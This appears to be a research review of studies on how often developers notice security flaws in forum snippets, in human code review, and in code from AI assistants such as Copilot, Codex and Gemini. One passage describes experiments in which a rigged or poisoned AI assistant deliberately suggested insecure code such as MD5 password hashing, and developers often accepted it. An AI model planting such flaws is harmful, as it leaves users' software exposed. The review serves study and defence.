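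Poor examples from the web clearly did some harm in this experiment. Eleven developers who used the PyCrypto library chose DES, an outdated and insecure encryption method. Nine of them named blog or Stack Overflow posts they had consulted, and the researchers later found insecure code in those posts. But across all the tasks, pasting code roughly tripled the odds that a solution worked and had no clear effect on whether it was secure. The researchers had asked people to use the library's official documentation where possible, so much of the pasted code may have come from there.

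### Nobody counted the rejected snippets

None of this research gives a detection rate, the share of people who find a known flaw. Suppose 1,000 programmers see an insecure snippet, 900 recognise the flaw and 100 copy the code. Now suppose only 111 see it, 11 recognise the flaw and 100 copy it. The detection rate is 90% in the first case and about 10% in the second, but a researcher who searches finished apps will find 100 copies in both.

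Page views don't show how many developers considered copying a snippet, because many visitors never intended to copy anything. The number of apps containing a snippet doesn't show how many developers decided to copy it either, because one developer can publish several apps and a library can carry the same code into many more. In the 2017 study, the average insecure snippet matched code in about 4,540 apps, while the questions containing such snippets averaged about 2,250 views.

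Interviews have the same gap. Bai and colleagues invited only developers whose projects contained a flaw, which left out anyone who had spotted the flaw and moved on. The researchers acknowledged this and said they could not identify a comparison group. The laboratory experiments count every participant, but they mostly measure the code people hand in, so they usually don't show whether a developer rejected bad snippets before choosing one. Experiments in which people review code with planted flaws avoid these problems.

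Developers also seem to make the same mistakes very often without copying. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis by Egele and colleagues of 11,748 Android apps, of which 88% broke at least one of six rules for using cryptography. *CryptoExplorer* (2020) cites another, of 2,324 Java projects on GitHub, in which more than 72% misused cryptography at least once. These studies used different rules and samples, so their figures aren't directly comparable with 97.9%. But because misuse is so common in software generally, it's hard to say how much copying adds to it.

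### Secure snippets spread too

Copying can also improve a program, since a programmer who doesn't understand encryption may do better with an expert's snippet than by writing their own code. The 2017 study reports 73,839 apps with a secure snippet, though its counts for each kind of code add up to fewer than 29,000. Even the lower figure means that copying had spread a lot of good code as well as bad.

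Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, tried to help secure snippets spread further. For 99.37% of the insecure encryption examples on Stack Overflow, they found a similar example on the site that did the same job securely. Many TrustManagers were empty, so some of these secure examples presumably do the job in a different way. They built a modified version of the site that automatically classifies each snippet, warns users about insecure code and links to secure alternatives. If a user copies the insecure code anyway, the site shows a reminder. It also ranks secure posts higher in search results.

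In an experiment with two common encryption tasks, people who used the modified site wrote significantly more secure code than a control group, and their code worked just as well. This suggests that many developers who choose insecure code don't prefer it, and will use a secure version if it's equally convenient. It doesn't show that they can tell secure code from insecure code, because the site did that for them.

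### Forum answers and assistants' answers

A knowledgeable commenter on Stack Overflow can warn everyone who later reads the page, but an AI assistant usually writes code for one person, so no stranger will later point out a mistake. How much the user loses depends on how good the forum discussion was. Votes and accepted answers were almost no help in judging security, and only seven of the 32 TrustManager answers had any warning. Forums usually offer several answers to compare, but only seven of the 104 developers who told Bai and colleagues how they judged forum code said they compared answers.

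An assistant also fits its code to the request. Forum snippets are written for somebody else's problem, so the person copying one may have to change names, adjust settings and work out where it belongs, which gives them a reason to read it. Code from an assistant can arrive with the right names in the right file, and the user may have nothing left to change. This difference may be smaller than it seems, though. Bai and colleagues cite a study of 289 source files that credited Stack Overflow, in which only 31.5% of the developers had modified the code before using it. A better fit can also improve security, if the assistant takes account of what the program is for, and the user can ask the assistant about the code straight away.

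Old flaws are harder to trace in code from an assistant than in copied code. Jallow and colleagues could find and notify 43 projects because their code still closely resembled a public post. An assistant may write the same mistake differently for every user, with no original post to search for. The company behind the assistant can improve its future code, but existing programs keep their flaws, as the GitHub projects did.

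The people who copy code from forums also differ from those who use AI assistants. A forum snippet is of little use to someone who can't program, because they wouldn't know where to put it, but an assistant can write a whole application for someone who has never programmed. None of these studies included anyone like that. The developers in Bai and colleagues' survey had nine years' experience on average, and both experiments by Acar and colleagues used people who could already program.

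## How many security flaws do human reviewers find?

When researchers plant a security flaw in a short piece of code and don't mention security, between 3% and 65% of reviewers find it, depending on the flaw. Asking reviewers to look for security problems helps, sometimes a great deal, but between 19% and 68% still miss the flaw. These figures come from only four flaws in two experiments, so an average would mean little. Unlike the searches for copied snippets, the experiments measure detection rates. Nearly all the reviewers were programmers, and they reviewed code written by people.

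### Thirty hired developers

*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers whose only task was to find security flaws in a web application. The application had seven known flaws of three kinds: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. None of the developers found all seven.

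Developers with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a tendency to report more. A reviewer who flags every database query will catch every SQL injection, but the people who handle the reports will soon stop reading them.

### A textbook attack and a negative number

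In their 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked 146 people to review the holiday program, which contained either the SQL injection or the unchecked number of days. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers said only that they wanted to improve code review, so the first review was unprompted.

Of the 80 people who received the version with an SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 people whose version accepted a negative number of days, only 14 (21%) noticed. Reviewers were therefore about three times as likely to find the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely to be found, but their figure is a ratio of odds. The odds were 52 to 28 (about 1.86) for the SQL injection and 14 to 52 (about 0.27) for the other flaw, which gives a ratio of 6.9.

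Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, a mistake in handling an unusual case, which the researchers added to check that reviewers were taking the task seriously. About half of the reviewers found it. Of the 66 whose version had the negative-number flaw, 37 (56%) found the bug, so many of those who missed the flaw must have been reading with some care.

Both flaws come from trusting whatever the user enters, but the reviewers' explanations suggest why the negative number was so much harder to find than the SQL injection. Those who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. One wrote, "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection." Such a reviewer only had to recognise a familiar attack. People who caught the negative number tended to credit a general habit of checking user input. They had to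 think of an attack themselves, because nothing about a multiplication suggests one.

This explanation is plausible but not fully established. The experiment included only one flaw of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of familiarity from other differences between the flaws, such as how dangerous each one looks.

### Warnings and instructions

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the negative number, only 7 did. That brought the totals to 65 of 80 (81%) and 21 of 66 (32%). (For the negative number, the paper's text gives 18% at first and 40% in the end, but the counts in its tables work out at 21% and 32%.)

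Every second review came after a warning, so rereading the code may account for some of the improvement. People who thought they had already found the vulnerability could also skip the second review. Eight people who missed the negative number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so some of them may not have looked again.

In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues dealt with the first problem by randomly assigning people to separate groups. They had 150 people review the 160-line registration program, which had two flaws. It hashed passwords with MD5, and it leaked information through a log file. If the database reported an error while saving a new user, the program copied the whole query into the log, including the user's email address and password data. Users of the site would never see the log, but anyone with access to it could read those details.

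In one group of 33 reviewers who got no security instructions, one found the leak and seven found the MD5 problem. The researchers told another group of 41 that they were interested in security issues, and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. In that group, 19 found the leak and 25 found the MD5 problem. This instruction was weaker than the 2021 warning because it didn't reveal that the code had a flaw. It was also more realistic, since a manager can ask for a security review of every change but can't know in advance which changes are flawed.

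The table combines the two experiments. For 2021, the middle column shows how much the rate rose among the same people after the warning, and for 2022, it shows how much higher the rate was in the instructed group.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Added by the prompt | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Negative number (2021) | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| MD5 (2022) | 21% | 40% | 39% |
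| Information leak (2022) | 3% | 43% | 54% |

### Checklists

The other 76 people in the 2022 experiment got the same security instruction plus a checklist. Braz and colleagues based the checklists on a 78-item list published by OWASP, an organisation that promotes software security. One group of 35 got 22 questions, some unrelated to the program. Another group of 41 got only seven, all relevant to the code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two planted flaws, and the researchers asked people to work through every item.

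The checklists made little difference. In both checklist groups, 46% found the leak, the same as with the plain instruction. For MD5, the rate was 57% with the longer list, 68% with the shorter one and 61% with the plain instruction. (The paper also gives 61% for the shorter list, but its count of 28 out of 41 is 68% and matches the paper's overall total.) The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. The shorter list's seven-point advantage over the plain instruction has a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points worse to 28 points better.

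Some people with a checklist said it made them look at the logging code again. But asking whether the hashing algorithm is strong enough doesn't help a reviewer who believes that MD5 is strong. Six people who had a checklist and missed the MD5 problem said they lacked the necessary knowledge. Three others said the checklist led them to look for more information, and one of them searched the web to find out how strong MD5 was. A checklist may be more useful if it names the algorithms to reject, though someone would have to keep the list up to date.

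Taking all three instructed groups together, 43 of 117 people found both flaws and 33 found neither. Nobody in the uninstructed group found both.

### Attention and knowledge

Telling reviewers to focus on security doesn't give them knowledge they lack. The middle column of the table roughly measures how many reviewers could find the flaw but needed a reason to look for it.

The MD5 results fit this account well. In the uninstructed group, 10 of 33 people said they had missed the flaw because they lacked knowledge or experience. In the group given only the instruction, 16 of 41 still missed it, and lack of knowledge was the most common reason they gave. So perhaps a third of these reviewers didn't know enough about MD5, and many of the others knew but weren't thinking about security.

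The results for the leak are less clear-cut. Reviewers who missed it despite the instruction more often said they had overlooked it than that they lacked knowledge. Evidently, thinking about security in general doesn't guarantee that someone will examine the few lines that handle a database error. The only reviewer to find the leak without an instruction worked at a bank that regularly warned staff about sensitive information in logs, and so had learned where to look.

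Reviewers' explanations for missing a flaw are least convincing for the negative number. They mostly blamed inattention or said they had been concentrating on other parts of the code, but only 7 of 52 found the flaw when the researchers told them there was a vulnerability. The researchers showed them the answer before asking why they had missed it, and a flaw this simple looks obvious once somebody points it out. Most of these reviewers probably weren't in the habit of considering dishonest input.

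Attention to security also matters when people write code. In an experiment that Braz and colleagues describe, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to program password storage. None of the 20 students whose task description left out security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security and eight did not.

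Outside experiments, reviewers seem to think about security much less often than they say they do. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 people and first asked which issues they focused on when reviewing code. Only nine mentioned security, but when the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. Most respondents worked on security-sensitive software for companies or projects that expected them to keep it secure, but two thirds said their companies provided no security training. The rates at which unprompted reviewers find flaws are therefore probably more realistic for many working developers.

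### Years of experience

In several experiments, years of experience poorly predicted how well developers spotted security flaws. In Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018), *API Blindspots*, 109 Java developers each read six short programs and answered questions about what the programs did, including one about security. Four of the six programs used a library function that is easy to misuse, and the researchers didn't tell the developers that the study was about security. Developers answered the security question less accurately when the program contained one of these functions, and those with more programming experience did no better at spotting the problem.

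*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (2023), by Brun, Lin and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 129 Python developers. One of the programs asks for a file's location and reports whether the file exists. The function that reads the user's answer also runs it as Python code, so an attacker could type a command instead of a location. As in the original experiment, professionals with many years of experience made mistakes on such programs as often as relative novices. Brun and colleagues concluded that having one experienced developer review all the code isn't a sufficient safeguard.

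Specific kinds of practice may matter more than years of experience. In the 2021 review experiment, people who reviewed code often, or who actively thought about vulnerabilities while programming, were more likely to find the planted flaw. People who had taken security courses or kept up with security news were also more likely to find the SQL injection. Years of work as a developer made no significant difference.

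The evidence is mixed on whether experience affects how securely people write code. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) cites an experiment by Acar and colleagues with 307 GitHub users, in which code security varied with years of experience. It also cites work by Naiakshina and colleagues in which years of Java experience had no significant effect and people who understood the security concepts didn't always write secure code.

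### Adding more reviewers

Several reviewers are more likely than one to catch a flaw, but Edmundson and colleagues thought that the number needed could make manual review expensive and impractical. Based on the 2021 results, if reviewers' misses were independent of each other, three unprompted reviewers would be enough for a 95% chance that at least one found the SQL injection. The same chance of catching the negative number would take 13.

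Even 13 is probably too optimistic, because reviewers with similar training are likely to have the same gaps. A second reviewer won't help catch a use of MD5 if neither reviewer knows that it is weak. Thompson and Wagner analyzed 3,126 open-source projects and found that those with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference (cited in *SeRe*, 2026).

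### Reviews of real projects

Reviewers in an online experiment lose nothing if they miss a flaw. Reviewers who maintain a product may do better, because they know its code and may have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. Charoenwet and colleagues studied 135,560 review comments from two such products, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness that can lead to security problems.

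But reviewers commented relatively little on some of the mistakes that had caused vulnerabilities before. Memory errors and poor resource management each accounted for between 17% and 29% of the projects' known vulnerabilities, but only 4% to 9% of the comments about weaknesses. This suggests that reviewers often miss these errors, but their detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewed code contained.

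The same problem affects a finding by Di Biase and colleagues, cited in *SeRe*, that only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned security. Most changes to a browser may have no security flaw to comment on. *SeRe* also cites a study in which reviewers of real projects often missed SQL injection, the flaw that was easiest to find in the laboratory. This may be because the vulnerable query can be one line among hundreds in a large change.

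Developers don't always fix the problems that reviewers notice, either. In OpenSSL and PHP, developers tried to fix about 40% of the weaknesses that reviewers raised. They left nearly a fifth unfixed because they couldn't agree on a solution. In 6% to 9% of cases, the project accepted the change before the discussion was resolved.

### Volunteers and short programs

The detection rates in the laboratory may be higher or lower than in ordinary work. Braz and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and developer forums, and gave five dollars to charity for each complete response. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, only 165 finished it. Those who finished were probably more interested in code review than the average developer, and perhaps better at it. The programs were also short, with everything needed to find the flaw on one page. All of this probably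 raised the detection rates. But the reviewers didn't know the code and had no stake in it, which may have lowered the rates.

The small groups also make the detection rates uncertain. One success among 33 reviewers is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 15%. Seven successes among 33 are compatible with a rate from about 11% to 38%. The large effect of the security instruction is much more certain than any individual rate.

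Neither review experiment seems to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), but its 125 participants, mostly master's students, didn't have to find the flaw themselves. The researchers described a vulnerability and asked them to choose between two AI-written repairs. Participants preferred repairs that clearly explained how they fixed the problem. The researchers then falsely told them that a human had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this when explaining their final choice, but there were signs that people tended to switch to the repair they believed a human had written.

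## Do developers notice security flaws in code an assistant wrote for them?

Developers usually don't notice security flaws in code an assistant wrote for them. In an experiment published in July 2026, 44 professional developers each did one security task with an AI assistant. Only three of them called their code insecure afterwards, though the researchers found flaws in every program they analysed. But the developers weren't much better at judging code they had written without the assistant, so AI is at most part of the problem. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether an assistant makes code less secure, and most measured the finished code rather than what developers noticed in it.

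### A secure connection and a Gmail counter

Mousavi and colleagues recruited the 44 developers through a freelancing website. All had at least a year's experience with Java, but they didn't need any security knowledge. Everyone did two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without any AI tool. The researchers varied the task order and which task each person did with Copilot, so that for each task 22 people had Copilot and 22 didn't. Everyone could search the web. The researchers told the developers in advance that their solutions would be judged on security, so they had more reason to look for flaws than many people have at work.

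The first task was to write code that opens a TLS connection to a server, using the Java library whose raw sockets leave the name check to the programmer. The developers' mistakes were allowing an outdated version of TLS, accepting every certificate, and leaving out the name check.

The second task was harder. The developers had to write the part of a desktop program that gets a user's permission to access Gmail, so that the program could show how many unread messages the user had. This part uses OAuth, a protocol that gives a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program opens a Google page where the user agrees, and Google sends back a code. The program then exchanges the code for an access token, which it uses to access the inbox.

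The program can count the messages correctly even if it leaves out several of OAuth's protections. One is the state parameter, a random value that the program sends with its request and checks for in the response, which stops an attacker from slipping in a response to some other request. Another is PKCE, which proves that the program exchanging the authorization code is the one that asked for it.

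Copilot helped people a lot in getting the programs to work. Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

Security hardly changed. These are the results for the connection task:

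| Mistake | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified TLS version | 18 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Accepts every certificate | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| No check of the server's name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

None of the Gmail programs that Mousavi and colleagues analysed used the state parameter or PKCE. Two developers without Copilot also sent data over an unencrypted connection, which nobody with Copilot did.

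The standard was strict. A single mistake made a program insecure, and a connection program that didn't specify a TLS version counted as flawed because it might fall back on an old one. None of the unassisted programs was fully secure, so the experiment could have shown Copilot raising the share of secure programs but not lowering it, and it found no increase.

Copilot ran on GPT-4o, the newest model it offered at the time but an old one by late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but newer models' results on SusVibes suggest it would still make some. Developers also wouldn't know more about security just because they used a better model.

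### "I believe that I solved this task securely"

After each task, the developers said how far they agreed with that statement. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer | Connection, with Copilot | Connection, without | Gmail, with Copilot | Gmail, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Neutral | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Agree or strongly agree | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |

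Over both tasks, three developers called their code insecure when they had used Copilot and eight did when they hadn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some of the eight may have meant that their program was unfinished, since most people without Copilot never got the Gmail task working. With or without Copilot, 31 of 44 (70%) thought their code was secure. So Copilot didn't make these developers more confident, though more of them gave a neutral answer when they used it.

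A developer who calls insecure code secure has either missed a flaw or seen it and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. The other answers are harder to interpret, since someone who disagreed that their code was secure may have known that the name check was missing or may just have felt uneasy about an unfamiliar library. The survey had no question about what was wrong with the code, so even the three developers who called their assisted code insecure can't be counted as having detected a flaw by the standard of the review experiments.

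Self-ratings also leave out flaws that developers noticed and fixed before finishing. One developer told Copilot to act as a security expert and got a connection program with all three mistakes, along with advice to replace the part that accepted every certificate. When the developer asked Copilot to double-check, it replaced that part, so a rating of the finished program can't show that anyone dealt with the flaw.

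This makes little difference for the missing name check. All 44 developers submitted a connection program without the check. Anyone who noticed the omission and thought it mattered should have disagreed that the program was secure, and only four did. Even if all four had the name check in mind, which seems unlikely, that would be 9% of the developers.

Few developers asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their prompts, but five had copied the wording from the task description. Of the other two, one asked for a double-check, and the other requested a review of the Gmail program but ignored the advice. Asking might have helped, since Copilot corrected some of the flaws when the researchers later told it to review the same code.

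### The Codex experiment

In the best-known experiment on this question, people with an AI assistant got worse results than people without one. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, short security-related programming problems. Of the participants, 33 had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without one. Both groups could use the web. The researchers dropped one problem because its wording was too vague and graded the answers to the other five.

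| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The folder task shows how a user can ask for secure code and accept code that only looks secure. One participant told the assistant not to open any file outside a folder called /safedir. The assistant wrote a function that refused any path that didn't begin with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. But the path /safedir/../secrets also begins with "/safedir", and it leads outside the folder because ".." means the parent folder. A secure version would work out the path's actual location before checking whether it is inside /safedir.

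On the encryption task, another participant received code that used a sound method, which produces both the encrypted text and a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. The assistant's code didn't return the tag, so the participant assumed it wasn't needed. The text was still encrypted and could be decrypted, so trying out the program would not have shown that anything was missing.

The results are less certain than they look because the unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The paper is also inconsistent about the database task. In the text, 36% of assisted answers and 7% of unassisted ones were open to SQL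 injection, but in the table the unassisted figure is 21%. The difference between the groups is significant only if 7% is correct.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Mousavi and colleagues found no such difference in confidence. The two papers can't show why their results differ. Professionals may be harder to reassure than students, or people may have seen assistants make more mistakes by the time of the later experiment.

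Perry and colleagues also found that people who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 1.5 among people with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure answers. For signing a message, the averages were 1.0 and 3.5. But the secure groups were very small. Only about four people with the assistant solved the folder task securely, and only one signed a message securely, so the 1.0 is one person's rating.

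If the link between distrusting the assistant and writing better code is real, distrust may have led people to check the assistant's code. Alternatively, people who knew about security may have written better code and also seen more reasons for distrust. The second explanation fits the database task, where people with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's suggestions directly into their programs, while the others copied 25%. One participant trusted the assistant because "it used library functions", but code that uses library functions can still misuse security APIs.

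Only about 4% of this assistant's users mentioned security or safety in a prompt, similar to the two of 44 who deliberately raised it with Copilot.

### Why other experiments found no harm

*Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) revisits an experiment published in the same year as Perry and colleagues' but with a different result. Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves and can easily corrupt it. Half the students had an AI assistant, and they introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the other half did.

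Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two tasks in C, a user sign-in and a more complex program for handling transactions. According to the summary in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, people with Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the complex problem, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one.

That paper also reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers hired 159 freelance developers to build a small website where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. A third had no AI tool, a third had the free version of Google's Gemini and a third had the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working programs for five flaws.

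| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The average security score out of five was 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with the paid version. These differences weren't statistically significant. The rates for each flaw suggest that Gemini helped with the two flaws programmers are most likely to have heard of but made little difference to the rest. Almost nobody in any group prevented cross-site request forgery, even though the researchers had asked for secure code.

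One reason the experiments disagree could be the programming language. Both of the earlier experiments that found little or no harm used C, which was also the one language in which Perry and colleagues saw no clear disadvantage. Their C task gives little evidence about what happens when people accept an assistant's code, because the assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go and nobody copied its code directly. Sandoval suggests another reason, that people make so many mistakes in C anyway that a few more or fewer are hard to see.

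The tasks also test different skills. Writing a linked list mostly requires careful memory handling, while signing a message requires knowing which library has a safe source of random numbers, so an assistant could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

Newer models may explain some of the better results, but not Sandoval's. That experiment used a weaker version of Codex than Perry and colleagues did, yet showed less harm.

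Small samples make it harder to tell real disagreement from chance. Asare and colleagues had only 25 participants in all. The Gemini experiment was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a smaller one in either direction.

The researchers also measured security differently. Sandoval and colleagues counted critical bugs, while Perry and colleagues graded whole answers. Perry's team put answers that didn't run, or that they couldn't judge, in a separate category that didn't count as secure. On the signing task, 36% of assisted answers fell into that category, compared with 14% of unassisted answers, so part of the assistant's poor score reflects code that didn't work. Mousavi and colleagues classed a program as insecure if it contained even one misuse.

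These disagreements are about the security of the code, which depends on the assistant as well as the user. If an assistant stops suggesting code that is vulnerable to SQL injection, its users will write safer programs without noticing any flaws. To find out what users notice, researchers have to know that the assistant suggested a flaw and then see what the user did with it.

### Assistants that suggest a planted flaw

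Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (2025) with 76 freelance developers who had to write code for storing passwords. Three of the four groups used an imitation of ChatGPT rigged to suggest MD5, the same weak hash as in the review experiment by Braz and colleagues. The researchers tried security prompts, guidelines and warnings about insecure suggestions, which made people more aware of security. However, 32% of those who got a warning still accepted a weak suggestion, wrongly thinking it was secure.

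That is close to the share of reviewers who seemed not to know enough about MD5, though the two experiments measured different things. Experience also doesn't seem to protect developers enough against a bad assistant. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh and colleagues (2023) tested 30 professional developers and found that insecure suggestions from a tampered AI tool strongly influenced the code they wrote.

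Other developers ask for security but can't tell whether they got it. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) had 80 freelancers, split into four groups of 20, each write a registration page. One group could work as it liked, one had to use an AI assistant, one had to store passwords securely, and one had to do both. In the two groups without the security instruction, 32 of 40 people left the passwords readable in their first submission, compared with nine of 40 in the two groups with it. Requiring only the use of AI did not have the same effect, since 17 of the 20 people in that group left the passwords readable.

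The researchers then asked all 41 people to make the passwords secure. Six didn't revise their programs, and most of them thought there was nothing to fix. They had used Base64, which rewrites data in a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. Anyone can reverse it without a key, but a Base64 password looks scrambled in the database, so in this case looking at the result was misleading.

The assistant seems to have helped people who had both instructions. None of the 13 who used an assistant left passwords readable, but six of the seven who didn't use one left them readable. Those seven had already ignored one of the instructions, so they may have been less careful. If the assistant was responsible, it helped by supplying secure code on request, and the developers didn't need to spot any flaws.

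Yardim and colleagues also watched 21 computer science students do a similar task in a laboratory. Fourteen of them said they didn't trust an AI assistant's suggestions about security, but only two checked each piece of code before using it. ChatGPT recommended a secure password hash to one student in the middle of an answer about other things. The student used the rest of the answer but left out the hash.

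### From writing to reviewing

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) suggest why developers who know about security may not use that knowledge when working with an assistant. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that engineers used to think about security while writing code and now leave it until they review the assistant's code.

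Developers are plausibly less likely to think about security flaws when an assistant writes the code. A programmer who writes a database query by hand has to decide how to insert what the user typed, which is a natural moment to think of SQL injection, but one who asks an assistant for a search page can describe the page without making that decision.

According to Bappy and colleagues, none of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it in an interview. (One passage in the paper gives the number who didn't mention it as 12.) Two of them found a flaw that the task hadn't pointed to. One found it by reading the code and noticing that a function for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit somebody else's profile by sending a different ID. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns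 remained, and it raised the possibility of an attack that floods the server with traffic.

Two of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The engineers also chose between three tasks, so they didn't all have the same flaws to find. Nothing depended on the result, and one engineer who was happy with the code said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". The evidence that security thinking has moved is weaker still, because it relies on people's memories of how they used to work, which nobody observed at the time.

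If Bappy and colleagues are right, though, the change is bad for catching subtle flaws, because it leaves them to the kind of unprompted review in which people missed many of the planted flaws.

Many developers believe they catch insecure suggestions. *Tab, Tab, Bug*, a 2026 paper on editors that propose a programmer's next change, includes a survey in which 81% of respondents said they had seen insecure suggestions. But people can report only the flaws they recognised, so the survey can't show how many they accepted without noticing. Junior security practitioners were over-represented among the respondents who hadn't noticed any, despite their training.

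## Do people look further when the code runs and the tests pass?

Most people look further, but often not in a way that would reveal the mistake. In an experiment published in October 2026, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes gave them faulty code that passed its tests. They did some checking of their own in 65 of 71 such tasks, but fixed the fault in only 28. The faults were logic errors, and people would probably do worse with most subtle security flaws.

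### Who says they check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code. A third were non-developers with no programming training, a third were novices who had taken courses or done small projects, and a third were professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it, and about 45% of the novices said they often do. Non-developers' answers varied more, and they were the only group in which anyone said they never check.

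The groups gave much more similar answers to other questions. The typical respondent in each group denied running code without checking it first, and agreed that AI-written code is useful for prototypes but often flawed. The groups differed more in what they did when code broke. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another attempt instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. But a subtle security flaw doesn't break anything, so it wouldn't prompt either response.

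People were describing their own habits, and they may have made themselves sound more careful than they are. Professionals who reported "checking" may have meant reading the code, while most non-developers can do little more than try out the program. The groups aren't clear-cut either. Fawzy and colleagues recruited people online through Prolific and asked about their programming experience twice, about four weeks apart. Of the 96 people whose answers could be matched, 25 put themselves in a different group the second time.

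People who spent more hours a week coding without AI said they checked more often. Once the researchers controlled for those hours and for how much people vibe coded, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Writing code may teach people to check it, or careful people may both code more without AI and check more often.

An earlier review by the same researchers, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), gives a worse impression. It collected 132 descriptions of checking habits from blogs, articles and forums. People skipped checks in 36% of them, simply trusted the code in 18%, and tested or edited it carefully in 29%. These are shares of descriptions, not of people. The researchers also excluded experienced developers who reviewed everything critically, which makes careful checking look rarer than it is.

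### Six tasks with a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the October experiment, which recorded what people did instead of asking them. All 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each had an AI agent write six short functions that a gym might need, such as one that lists who attended each class.

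In two of the six tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the requirements in the task description. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the tests before they could hand it in, but the researchers told them beforehand that the tests covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

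Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, and the beginners' figure represents about two defects resolved among six people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The rate varied even more from one defect to another:

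| Task | What the agent's code did wrong | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Add up each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
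| List who attended each class | Left members out of the second class they attended | 3 of 12 |
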